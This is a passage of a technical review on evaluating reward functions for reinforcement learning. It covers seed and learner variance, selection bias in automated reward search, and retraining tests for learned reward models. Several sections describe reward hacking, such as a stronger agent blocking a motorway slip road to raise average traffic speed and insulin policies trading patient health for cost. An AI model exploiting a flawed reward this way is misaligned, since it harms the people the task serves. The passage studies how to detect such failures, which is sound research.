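Here σ_L is the standard deviation across learners of the true difference between the rewards, and σ_S is the standard deviation of the difference between one run with each reward on the same learner. Running more seeds reduces only the second term, while adding learners reduces both.

The table uses σ_L = 0.2, σ_S = 0.3 and 40 runs per reward.

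| Learners | Seeds per learner | Standard error | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.21 | Cannot be calculated |
| 4 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.085 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.057 | 0.12 |

With four learners, the standard error couldn't fall below 0.10 even with unlimited seeds. The interval is also wider because the tester estimates the variation between learners from only four differences. If one reward is better by 0.2 on average, a test with 20 learners and two seeds each will usually detect the difference, while a test with four learners and ten seeds each, which takes the same number of runs, usually won't.

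One seed per learner gives the smallest standard error, but the tester can't distinguish a learner that does badly with a reward from an unlucky run. With two seeds per learner, the tester can estimate the variation both between learners and between seeds, and the standard error is only slightly larger.

Running more seeds per learner makes sense if each new learner takes a lot of compute to set up. If tuning a learner takes as much compute as c runs, the best number of seeds per learner is about (σ_S/σ_L)√c. For c = 9 and the standard deviations in the table, this gives 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 seeds.

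If the tester already knows which learners people will use, the differences between those learners are part of the answer and not a source of error, so the first term disappears. For a company with exactly four learners, running ten seeds for each gives a standard error of √(0.09/40) = 0.047, but the company can't extend the result to a fifth learner.

The tester can analyse such a test by averaging the results over seeds for each learner and reward, taking the difference between rewards for each learner, and calculating a t interval from the L differences. With four learners, treating all 40 runs per reward as independent would give a standard error of about 0.057, half the correct value.

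### Randomness at several levels

An automatic search for a reward function can end with a different reward each time, and repeated training on any one of those rewards gives different agents. Dierkes and colleagues ran five searches for each method and trained ten new agents per search, which gave them 50 scores per method.

These 50 scores contain less information than 50 independent ones, because the ten agents from one search are all affected by the same random variation in that search. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 between searches and 1 between training runs within a search, the standard error of the average is √(1/5 + 1/50) = 0.47. Treating the scores as independent would give √(2/50) = 0.20.

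The number of searches matters more than the number of agents per search, but each search took as much compute as 133 training runs with PPO or 80 with SAC. If results vary as much between searches as between agents within a search, the rule for compute-heavy learners gives √133 ≈ 12 agents per search for PPO and √80 ≈ 9 for SAC, so ten was a good choice.

Dierkes and colleagues analysed the scores with a *mixed-effects model*, which describes each score as a sum:

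$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{effect of the method} + \text{luck of the search} + \text{luck of the training run}$$

A mixed-effects model treats the method's effect, which the researchers want to know, as a *fixed effect* and chance variation between searches as a *random effect*. It estimates how much searches vary and includes that variation in the uncertainty of the method's effect. Unlike simple averaging, it can also handle unequal numbers of runs and several sources of variation at once.

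The way they applied it probably overstates the certainty of some differences. Before testing, they removed scores more than two standard deviations from the model's prediction, between two and nine out of 100 in each comparison. If deviations from the prediction were normally distributed, this rule would remove about 5% of good data and make the standard deviation of the rest about 12% too small. A removed score may also come from a failed run, which anyone choosing a method would want to know about.

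They then used a Wald test, which relies on a normal distribution and so assumes that the model has estimated the variation precisely. With five searches on each side, a t distribution with about 8 degrees of freedom is more appropriate, and it turns a Wald p-value of 0.05 into about 0.09. One of their p-values, for PPO on Ant, is below 10⁻²⁴⁰, whereas a permutation test that shuffles five searches against five can't give a p-value below 0.008. Differences as large as that one are real on any analysis. In the same task, the small advantage of tuning only the hyperparameters over joint tuning had a p-value of 0.017, which would rise to about 0.04 with the t distribution, so it is best treated as unresolved.

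A tester can compare rewards across learners with a mixed-effects model, using the reward as a fixed effect and the learner as a random one. The model must let the difference between rewards vary from learner to learner (a *random slope*). If it lets only each learner's overall level vary, it treats variation in this difference as ordinary noise between runs. For four learners with ten seeds each, this would again give a standard error of about 0.057 instead of 0.11. With so few learners, the t interval from one difference per learner is easier to check and about as good.

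## Combining results across learners and confirming the choice

After training several rewards with several learners, the tester has a table of average task scores and has to choose a reward from it. Suppose three rewards have these success rates with four learners:

| Reward | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 4 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
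| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.638 | 0.40 |

A designer who tests only on learner 1 picks A, which beats B there by 0.95 to 0.70. Over all four learners, B has the best mean, although it doesn't win on any single learner. A has the worst mean, so it is overfit to learner 1. Adding learner 2 to the test wouldn't help, because A wins there too. Adding learner 3 instead would, since B then has the best mean at 0.70, ahead of C at 0.60 and A at 0.575.

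### Means, worst cases and ranks

The plain mean is the right summary if users are equally likely to have each of the four learners. If they aren't, the tester should weight the learners by how common they are. If learners 1 and 2 are equally common, and so are learners 3 and 4, B has the best weighted mean when learners 1 and 2 together make up 40% to 67% of users. A is best above that range, and C is best below it.

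The worst case matters more if a failure would be serious and the tester can't predict who will use the reward. B also has the better worst score, but that score is noisy and usually too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy averages. If a reward's true score is 0.675 with every learner and each average has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest of four averages will be about 0.57, and the lowest of ten about 0.52. A reward tested on more learners therefore looks less robust, so worst scores are comparable only between rewards tested on the same learners.

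Average rank cannot separate the three rewards in this table. B comes second with every learner, while A and C each come first twice and last twice, so all three average 2. Counting first places is worse, because it puts B last. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ranks reward design methods with a Bradley–Terry model, which rates each competitor by how often it beats the others. On its scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Here each reward beats each rival with two of the four learners, so all three would get the same rating. All of these measures ignore that A beats B by 0.25 with two learners but loses by 0.50 with the other two.

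Rank correlations can still show which learners rank the rewards similarly. Kendall's τ is 1 between learners 1 and 2, 1 between learners 3 and 4, and −1 for the other four pairs. The average of −0.33 would hide these two groups, so the tester should report all six values. With only three rewards, though, two unrelated rankings agree perfectly by chance one time in six.

### Putting scores on a common scale

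The tester can average success rates directly because they all run from 0 to 1. But a test that covers several tasks may have to combine a success rate with a distance walked, which is on a different scale. Adkins and colleagues had this problem with two simulated robots, one of which had scores orders of magnitude larger than the other's.

They collect all the scores for a task, over every algorithm and setting, and find the 5th and 95th percentiles, p₅ and p₉₅. A score x then becomes

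$$\frac{x - p_5}{p_{95} - p_5}$$

Suppose the 5th and 95th percentile scores are 200 and 8,200 for a running robot, and 10 and 90 for a swimming one. A running score of 6,200 becomes 0.75, and a swimming score of 50 becomes 0.5. The highest 5% of scores fall above 1 and the lowest 5% below 0. Adkins and colleagues prefer percentiles to the minimum and maximum because percentiles vary less from one experiment to the next.

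To adapt this to rewards, a tester should calculate one pair of percentiles per task from all learners' scores together. Normalising each learner separately would exaggerate small differences. If a strong learner scores between 0.97 and 0.99 with every reward, separate normalisation would spread those scores from about 0 to 1, and a gap of 0.02 would count as much as a real failure elsewhere.

### The loss from using one reward for every learner

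Adkins and colleagues use the normalised scores to measure how much an algorithm depends on separate tuning for each task. They call this its *hyperparameter sensitivity*:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)$$

Γ(e, h) is the normalised score of setting h on task e, and |E| is the number of tasks. The first term is the average score when each task uses its own best setting, and the second is the average score of the best single setting. Suppose one setting scores 1.0 and 0.2 on two tasks, and another scores 0.7 and 0.9. Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.95 and the best single setting gives 0.80, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

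Their study compared PPO with six versions of it that normalise the advantages, the observations or the targets for estimating returns. They tested five values for each of four hyperparameters, which made 625 settings, and ran each algorithm 200 times at every setting on each of five simulated robots. The study took more than 4.3 million runs, or about 4.5 years on one graphics processor.

None of the six versions both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. All three ways of normalising advantages raised the score and the sensitivity. The score rose more than the sensitivity with the usual method, which uses the mean and standard deviation of a batch, but less with the other two, which divide by a range of recent returns. Some of the improvement that people credit to such additions may therefore come from tuning. The scores somewhat overstate how well fragile settings perform,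 because the researchers left out runs in which training broke down and dropped a setting only if this happened in more than 10% of its runs.

This section adapts the method of Adkins and colleagues by replacing tasks with learners and settings with rewards, a change they did not propose. In the example table, the best rewards for the four learners score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, an average of 0.875. The best single reward, B, averages 0.675, so users who all adopt B lose an average of 0.20 compared with using the best of the three rewards for their own learner.

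A rank correlation can't provide this figure. If the three rewards were within 0.02 of each other with every learner, the correlations could still be −1, but the loss would be at most 0.02, too small for the choice of reward to matter.

The loss depends on which learners are in the test. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by including easy environments. Including learners that score well with every reward similarly lowers the loss in a test of rewards. For example, adding four learners that score 0.90 with all three rewards would reduce the loss from 0.20 to 0.10.

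Noise has the opposite effect because it inflates the average of the separate maximums more than the maximum of the averages. Suppose 40 rewards are equally good with all four learners, and each reward's average with each learner has a standard error of 0.2. The calculation would still show a loss of about 0.22. A tester can avoid this by choosing the best rewards with half of the seeds and calculating the loss from the other half.

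### Comparing a learner with itself

Because noise alone can cause a low correlation between two learners, the tester also needs to know how well each learner agrees with itself.

With ten seeds per reward, the tester randomly splits learner 1's seeds into two halves of five, ranks the rewards by each half, and calculates τ between the two rankings. The tester repeats this for many splits, averages the τ values, and does the same for learner 2. The correlation between the learners should also use five seeds from each, because averages over ten seeds are less noisy and would make the comparison unfair.

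Suppose τ between the learners is 0.15. If τ between each learner's two halves is about 0.18, changing the learner hardly reduces the agreement, and the tester needs more seeds before drawing any conclusion. If τ between the halves is 0.80, the scores are reliable and the ranking of rewards really depends on the learner.

For ordinary correlations between scores, as opposed to ranks, a standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

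$$r_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}}$$

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the learners, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are the correlations between each learner's halves. If r₁₂ = 0.30, r₁₁ = 0.40 and r₂₂ = 0.50, the estimate is 0.30/0.447 = 0.67, so the learners agree much better than the raw correlation suggests. The estimate becomes very unstable if r₁₁ or r₂₂ is close to zero.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) incidentally shows how poorly one learner's results can agree with each other. Metoyer searched for rewards that help PPO agents in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each reward responds to four kinds of event (seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something), and three numbers set the response to each kind. One search drew 120 rewards at random. The other also tried 120, but used CMA-ES, an algorithm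 that tests candidates in groups and moves each new group towards the candidates that scored well.

Metoyer trained agents with every reward, using three seeds on each of two tasks, then retrained agents with the best three rewards from each search, using ten new seeds per task. The learner, settings and tasks stayed the same. The scores are success rates averaged over all of training.

| Search and candidate | Score in the search | Score with new seeds |
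|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random, 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random, 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random, 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 |

Only 5 of the 15 pairs are in the same order both times, so τ is −0.33. If Metoyer had switched from PPO to another algorithm for the new runs, this reversal would have looked like strong evidence that the best reward depends on the algorithm. Agreement would probably be better over all 240 rewards, because these six came from near the top, where the true differences are small, but a designer has to choose between those top rewards.

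### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the reward with the best score biases that score upward, just as tuning does for a hyperparameter setting. If 40 rewards are equally good and the tester trains one agent on each, the best score will be, on average, about 2.2 standard deviations above the true one. With a true success rate of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across runs, the chosen reward will appear to succeed about 92% of the time.

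The table gives the expected bias, in standard deviations between runs, if all the rewards are equally good and the scores follow a bell curve.

| Number of rewards | One seed each | Three seeds each | Ten seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5,196 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Reward functions usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead over the average is real. If true scores and noise both follow bell curves, the real share is, on average, the correlation between the candidates' scores in two independent batches of runs with the same learner. If the candidates average 0.50, the best scores 0.80, and that correlation is 0.5, the best guess for the winner's true score is 0.65. Choosing the winner is still sensible, since 0.65 is well above average, but publishing 0.80 would probably overstate its performance.

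Booth and colleagues picked the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] for its extreme gap between DDQN and A2C, and its scores in new runs illustrate the size of this effect. Its DDQN score fell by 40%, from 232,055 to about 139,000 (the midpoint of its interval). Its A2C score rose from 107 to about 15,000, because a score picked for being low is also partly luck. The gap between the algorithms shrank by almost half.

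In Metoyer's experiment, the best CMA-ES reward beat the best random reward by 0.707 to 0.610 during the search, but on new seeds the random reward was ahead by 0.632 to 0.596. All three CMA-ES rewards scored between 0.10 and 0.18 lower on new seeds. Metoyer suggested selection bias as the reason, but only after seeing the results. The three random rewards gained between 0.02 and 0.11, which selection bias can't explain, so chance must also have played a part. CMA-ES may be more prone to selection bias because its later candidates are similar to each other, so which one scores best is mostly luck.

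### Fresh seeds and held-out learners

As with a tuned hyperparameter setting, the remedy is to score the winner again with new seeds. This doesn't have to take much computation. Metoyer used 1,440 runs for the two searches and 120 for retraining the six finalists, which is 8% as many. Because those 120 runs decided which finalist to keep from each search, their scores were also biased, so Metoyer used 20 more seeds per task for the final tests. Metoyer also published the rule for choosing the winners before starting the searches, which prevented switching to a more convenient rule afterwards.

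Running new seeds on the same learner can't reveal whether a reward is overfit to that learner. In the example table, A would score about 0.95 again on learner 1, however many new seeds the tester ran. Detecting the overfitting requires *held-out learners*, which nobody used to design or choose the reward. If the tester chose A for its average of 0.925 on learners 1 and 2, testing it on learners 3 and 4 would reveal the mistake, because it averages 0.175 there.

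The tester should train a reference reward, such as the plain task metric, with the same held-out learners. Otherwise a low score might only mean that the learners are weak. Here C averages 0.825 with learners 3 and 4, so A's low score is due to the reward itself.

The results can also be less clear. Suppose the tester chooses on learners 1 and 3, picks B with an average of 0.70, and holds out learners 2 and 4. On those held-out learners, B averages 0.65 and C averages 0.675. Switching to C would make the held-out learners part of the choice, so C would need its own confirmation on further learners. The tester should report that B scored 0.65 on new learners and that the test couldn't establish whether B or C is better. It helps to define success in advance, for example as an average of at least 0.60 and a higher score than the plain task metric.

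Held-out learners are informative only if they differ from the others in ways that matter to users. The tester should hold out at least one algorithm of another type, and some discount factors and exploration rates from across the range that users work with.

A held-out task tests another kind of transfer. Metoyer compared the two winning rewards on a task that neither search had used. The CMA-ES reward had been slightly behind in the retraining but did clearly better on this task, although it solved it with only 4 of 20 seeds. A hand-designed reward for exploring, picking up keys and opening the locked door solved it with all 20. Metoyer also gave new agents an extra action that reset the reward's internal needs and rewarded them for using it. On one of the original tasks, this cut the average success rate over training from 0.829 to 0.136. The searches had never included that action, so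 they could not have favoured a reward that was robust to it.

Metoyer used the same PPO learner throughout, so these results don't show whether the rewards would help another algorithm. Metoyer cites earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, who trained rewards over many agents' lifetimes and found that they also helped other kinds of agents. Rewards from a search can therefore help new learners, but a tester has to check each time.

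### How an automated search chooses

Automated searches now try far more rewards than a person would, which makes selection bias a bigger concern. *Eureka* (2023) introduced the best-known system for such searches. A language model writes a batch of reward functions from the task description and the environment's code. The system trains a policy on each one and keeps the reward whose policy gets the highest task score. The model then writes a new batch based on that reward and a summary of how each of its components changed during training. Without this summary, the average score fell by 28.6%.

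Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RF-Agent*, call this a greedy search because only the best reward from each batch is kept. REvolve keeps a population of rewards and combines them. RF-Agent, their system, arranges all past rewards in a tree and balances improving the good ones against exploring new branches. All three methods choose rewards by their scores with the learner used in the search. Gao and colleagues define the problem for a single learning algorithm, such as PPO, so a perfect solution would be the best reward for that algorithm only.

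Greedy selection can keep a worse reward because of one lucky run. Suppose the current best reward has a true score of 0.60 but scored 0.80 in its only run. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, a new reward with a true score of 0.70 has only a 16% chance of beating 0.80, so the search will probably discard the better reward. Retraining the current best with a new seed in each round and using its average score would gradually correct the overestimate.

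*Eureka* reports that most of its rewards correlated only weakly with human-written ones, and that some of these weakly correlated rewards performed much better than the human-written ones. It suggests that the system can discover counterintuitive design principles. These rewards may also do better because they suit the particular learner used in the search. Training held-out learners on both kinds of reward would help distinguish these explanations.

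The best score so far also tends to rise as a search goes on, even if the feedback is useless. With eight equally good rewards per round and one run each, the best score would be 1.4 standard deviations too high after one round and 2.2 after five. To show that the feedback helps, researchers have to compare the search with one that tries the same number of rewards without feedback.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* made this comparison for Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks, dividing 16 candidates into rounds in different ways, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The number of rounds made no clear difference on seven tasks, several of which were easy enough to solve without feedback. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking and placing an object), a single round did worst, so feedback between rounds helped.

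### A good policy or a good reward

Some designers want only one trained policy, so a lucky run is as good as any other if they keep the policy and test it properly. Others want a reward that they can train on again. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) measure these two goals separately. Their system, LEARN-Opt, resembles Eureka, but a language model also writes the metrics for choosing between rewards.

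They ran ten searches per task and used the same seed for all training during the searches. They then trained agents with each search's final reward, once with that seed (peak performance) and once with each of four new seeds (generalisation performance). The table gives results for four of their five tasks, measured by fixed metrics that the system did not see.

| Task and metric | Default reward, new seeds | Average of ten searches, search seed | Average of ten searches, new seeds | Best of ten, new seeds |
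|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 6.27 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 4.93 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

On average, LEARN-Opt's rewards did worse with new seeds in all four tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls suggest that LEARN-Opt may overfit its rewards to the search seed. But the search seed might just be easy for these tasks. They could check this by training the default reward with that seed, but they report no such score. Eureka's rewards, which they tested the same way, did better with new seeds in three of the five tasks, so the pattern isn't consistent.

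The last column has its own selection bias, because Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best of the ten rewards by its score on the new seeds. In the cabinet task, the winner averaged 0.52 over four seeds with a standard deviation of 0.35, so its standard error is 0.175. If all ten rewards were equally good and equally variable, the best would look about 0.27 better than it is. Much of the winner's lead over the average score of 0.15 could therefore be luck. Keeping the best of ten searches is still reasonable, since the average search did worse than the default reward, but estimating how good the winner is needs another set of seeds.

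All of these runs used A2C with fixed hyperparameters. A reward with good generalisation performance therefore works with new seeds but may still fail with PPO or another discount factor. Booth and colleagues point out that automated pipelines often choose the reward first and keep it while they tune other parts, such as the neural network. They then train the final agent with a learner that was not used to choose the reward.

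### Comparing search methods

It is hard to tell which search works best from separate papers, because each uses a different language model, learner and budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods on 21 simulated control tasks, with the same language model writing all the rewards and the same learner for every method on a given task. Five of the methods ran five rounds of eight rewards, or 40 trained policies per search. The sixth, CARD, trains one reward at a time and used four trained policies per search.

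REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to a method called RDA on the fourth. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another by more than the confidence intervals. Gao and colleagues had reported that RF-Agent beat both Eureka and REvolve, but it had no such lead here. The matched-budget test cut RF-Agent from 11 rounds to 5 and used different tasks, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Even a matched budget may suit some methods better than others, just as a fixed hyperparameter setting can favour one reward.

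The researchers then took 30 design choices, such as showing the language model the environment's code, and measured what happened when they turned each one on. They used nine tasks and five seeds, and divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the original method on that task. Only four choices clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that had the highest return under its own reward during training
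- giving the language model a summary of the results instead of all the details
- using task success to rank the rewards
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the conversation.

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, 95% intervals would still suggest a benefit for about one of them by chance. They suggest a benefit for four, so at least some of these effects are probably real, although intervals based on nine tasks tend to be too narrow. The first item on the list works because it only compares versions of one policy trained on one reward, where a higher return shows that the policy has learned more of the rewarded behavior. An agent's own reward is still a bad way to compare agents trained on different rewards.

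The same paper also introduces a new method, ERA-U, which the researchers developed by trying 24 configurations on four of the tasks. The final version beat RDA, its starting point, by 0.21 on those tasks. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the configuration based on its results there. They therefore ranked all the methods again without those four tasks, and then without all seven tasks they had used at any stage of development. ERA-U and a variant of it still took the top two places both times, which is good evidence that the method works on tasks that weren't used to design it.

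Each reward was tested with only one learner, so the result isn't evidence that the rewards work with others. The paper didn't aim to study transfer between learners, and a fixed learner was a sensible choice for comparing methods. A follow-up could retrain each search's final reward with three held-out learners and five seeds each, adding 15 runs to the 40 in a full search.

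## Testing learned reward models by training new policies

The reward functions discussed so far are formulas or programs that a designer can read. Some goals, such as walking naturally or giving a helpful answer, are too hard to write down that way. For these, designers often train a neural network on people's judgements of behaviour and use its output as the reward. This network, called a *reward model*, has no readable formula, so nobody can check it by hand. Training new policies on it is one of the main ways to find its faults.

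### Learning a reward while a policy trains

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, describe the usual method as a loop. The current policy acts, and the program stores short segments of its behaviour. A person compares pairs of segments and picks the better one in each. The reward model trains on all the choices so far, and the policy then trains on the updated reward model.

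To turn choices into rewards, the method assumes that people choose according to a Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{segment 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

R₁ and R₂ are the reward model's total rewards for the two segments. If the totals are 3 and 1, the formula predicts that a person will pick the first segment 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become more probable.

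These choices leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises the total of every 50-step segment by 5, so the predicted choices stay the same. The average level of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary. It can still affect exploration and, in tasks that may end early, change which policy is best. McKinney and colleagues' program rescales the learned reward to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the policy trains on it.

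### Why the original policy can hide a bad reward

The policy in this loop trains on a series of reward models. If it starts to exploit a mistake in one of them, people see the behaviour and mark it as worse, and the next reward model corrects the mistake. A new policy that trains on the final reward model gets no such corrections. It also starts out behaving differently from the original policy, so it passes through situations that the original policy left long ago or never reached. The reward model was trained on few or no comparisons from those situations.

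Suppose a reward model correctly gives 1 per step for staying in one room but mistakenly gives 1.3 per step in a corner of another room, which the original policy never visited. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the correct room is worth 100 and staying in the corner is worth 130. The corner is still worth 0.99²⁰ × 130 ≈ 106 to an agent 20 steps away, so the best policy for this reward leaves the correct room. The original policy may get a perfect task score only because it never found the corner.

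McKinney and colleagues argue that if a designer keeps only the policy and discards the reward model, the method should be described as learning a policy, not a reward. The reward model needs its own test if anyone plans to use it with a better algorithm, a larger network or a changed environment.

### The retraining test step by step

1. Freeze the reward model, along with any constants that rescale its output.
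2. Start a policy with new random weights and no stored experience, and train it only on the frozen reward. Begin with the original algorithm, settings and number of steps, and use several new seeds.
3. Change the algorithm alone, then the training length alone, so that it's clear what caused any failure. Some runs should last several times as long as the original training.
4. Train policies with the same learners on a reference reward, such as the task metric itself.
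5. Measure the task score at regular intervals during training, and record the learned reward next to it.

The reference reward in step 4 shows what each learner can achieve. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) scales scores so that an existing baseline policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 1. If those two policies score 20 and 80 before scaling, a retrained policy that scores 65 gets (65 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.75.

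Step 5 helps to explain a failure. Because the reward model stays fixed here, the curve of the agent's own reward shows whether the policy is getting better at maximizing that model's reward. An agent's own reward is still a bad way to compare different reward functions.

| Learned reward during retraining | Task score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises and stays high | The reward works with this learner |
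| Rises | Stays low, or rises and then falls | The policy has found behaviour that the reward model overrates |
| Stays low | Stays low | The learner can't find the rewards or can't learn from them |

The tester should train new policies on the reward models from all the original runs, not only the run with the best policy. The best policy's score is partly due to luck, so new policies trained on that run's reward model would probably score lower even if the reward model were perfect.

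How to divide the runs depends on whether the claim is about one reward model or a method of learning rewards. A researcher who wants to publish a particular reward model needs to train many new policies on it. Evaluating a method requires many reward models, with a few new policies trained on each, for the same reason that testing an automatic search requires several searches.

### Longer first training, worse retraining

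McKinney and colleagues used this second design in HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run forward. The true reward is the robot's forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. A program chose between segments using the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward, so the data contained random errors but not the systematic errors a person would make. Each run of reward learning used 2,000 comparisons, spread over 50 rounds.

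The researchers varied how long the original policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million total steps, without changing the number of comparisons. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each frozen reward, for 50 retrainings per length.

Longer training produced better original policies, but the reward models from the longer runs produced worse new policies. A designer who looked only at the original policies would have picked the training length that gave the worst reward models. The new policies used the same algorithm (SAC) and hyperparameters as the original ones, so retraining from scratch was enough to expose the failures.

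The reason may be the comparisons used to train the reward models. In the 8-million-step runs, the policy trains for 160,000 steps between rounds of comparisons, compared with 20,000 in the shortest runs. If a policy takes about 300,000 steps to learn to run well, the short runs collect around 600 of their 2,000 comparisons before that point, and the long runs collect around 80. McKinney and colleagues show the comparisons from one 8-million-step run, where the segments are concentrated at high true rewards. A reward model trained on such data is given little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good behaviour, which a new policy has to learn first.

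They present this as a hypothesis. One could test it directly by adding comparisons from early or random policies to the long runs and checking whether retraining improves. The effect may also depend on the task. In a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to reach a corner, longer initial training didn't noticeably harm the new policies, although the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true one began to grow after 400,000 steps.

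### Averaging several reward models

A second, 20 × 20 grid has an inside room and an outside room, separated by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent gets reward for staying inside. The original policies spent most of their time inside, so the reward models had few comparisons from the outside room. This time McKinney and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training one, so bad luck in retraining can't explain a failure.

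With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, scoring close to zero. Averaging the scores of all the new policies would have hidden this. When the program instead averaged the rescaled outputs of an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

A rough calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose a network's errors in about 200 unvisited cells are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The largest error will be about 2.7 on average. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the largest error to about 1.2. If the inside room's reward is 2 higher than a typical outside cell's, the single network will probably predict a higher reward for some outside cell than for the inside room, but the ensemble probably won't. Networks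 trained on similar data share some errors, so the benefit will usually be smaller.

The ensemble made hardly any difference to the original policies. Without retraining, the researchers would have had no reason to prefer it.

### Longer training and stronger agents

Training policies with new random seeds tests whether a reward model works again under similar conditions. Training for longer is a harder test because the policy has more time to exploit errors in the reward model.

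Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried both on rewards they had repaired. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts from a faulty human-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. Each round trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a baseline policy. PBRR is designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already agrees with the comparisons. Where it disagrees, PBRR mainly lowers the reward for the worse behaviour instead of raising the reward for the better one.

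They trained new policies on the repaired rewards, with three seeds for each of three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, controlling self-driving cars on a motorway, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. At the original training length, the new policies were close to optimal in all three. With longer training, the pandemic policies improved, the traffic policies did at least as well as before, and the insulin policies eventually got worse.

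The original insulin reward put too much weight on the cost of treatment, so it produced policies that saved money at the expense of the patient's health. The repaired reward worked for policies with the original training budget but not for policies with a much larger one. Testing it with new seeds and the original training budget would have missed this failure.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible with the same algorithm, but a more efficient one might reach the same bad behaviour in fewer steps. If the task score is available during training, it is safer to monitor it and stop when it falls.

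They also prove that, under strong assumptions, the optimal policy for the repaired reward is at least as good as the baseline policy once repair no longer changes it. The assumptions include error-free comparisons that cover everything the two policies might do. The proof doesn't rule out what happened with insulin, because training stops before a real policy is optimal, and further training can lead to behaviour that no comparison has covered.

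A more capable agent can expose a faulty reward in the same way. McKinney and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt as the first systematic experiment on this. In that study, more capable agents, such as those with larger networks, sometimes scored higher on a faulty reward and lower on the true one. Pan and colleagues built the faulty rewards by hand to illustrate the problem, so we can't infer from their results how common it is.

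One of those faulty rewards was the average speed of traffic on a motorway with a slip road. Suppose 30 cars travel at 12 metres per second when everyone merges politely. If one self-driving car blocks the slip road, 20 cars can travel at 25 metres per second while 10 stand still, which raises the average to 16.7 metres per second. The reward will look fine if it is tested with an agent that can't work out how to block the road, because that agent will learn to keep traffic moving, but a stronger agent will get a higher reward by blocking it.

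Scores could also fall during long training because of the algorithm. Training the same algorithm on the reference reward separates this explanation from a faulty reward model. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) made this comparison with a language model that has to combine N numbers to reach a target K. With PPO on the true reward, accuracy kept improving, including on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. With PPO on a learned reward model, accuracy started to fall after a short period. Since both runs used PPO, the reward model was responsible for the fall.

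### What counts as the learner for a language model

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of one. The reward model usually gives one number to the whole response. Designers normally train the reward model first and freeze it, so every later training run on it resembles a retraining test. The policy doesn't start from random weights, though. It starts from a language model that can already write, and training usually maximises

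$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The learner therefore includes the starting model and λ as well as the algorithm, the other settings and the budget. Changing the starting model changes the learner, just as switching from Q-learning to PPO does.

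### Benchmark accuracy and results after training

Training a language model is expensive, so developers usually judge reward models by a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must score the one good response above three others, so random guessing gets 25%.

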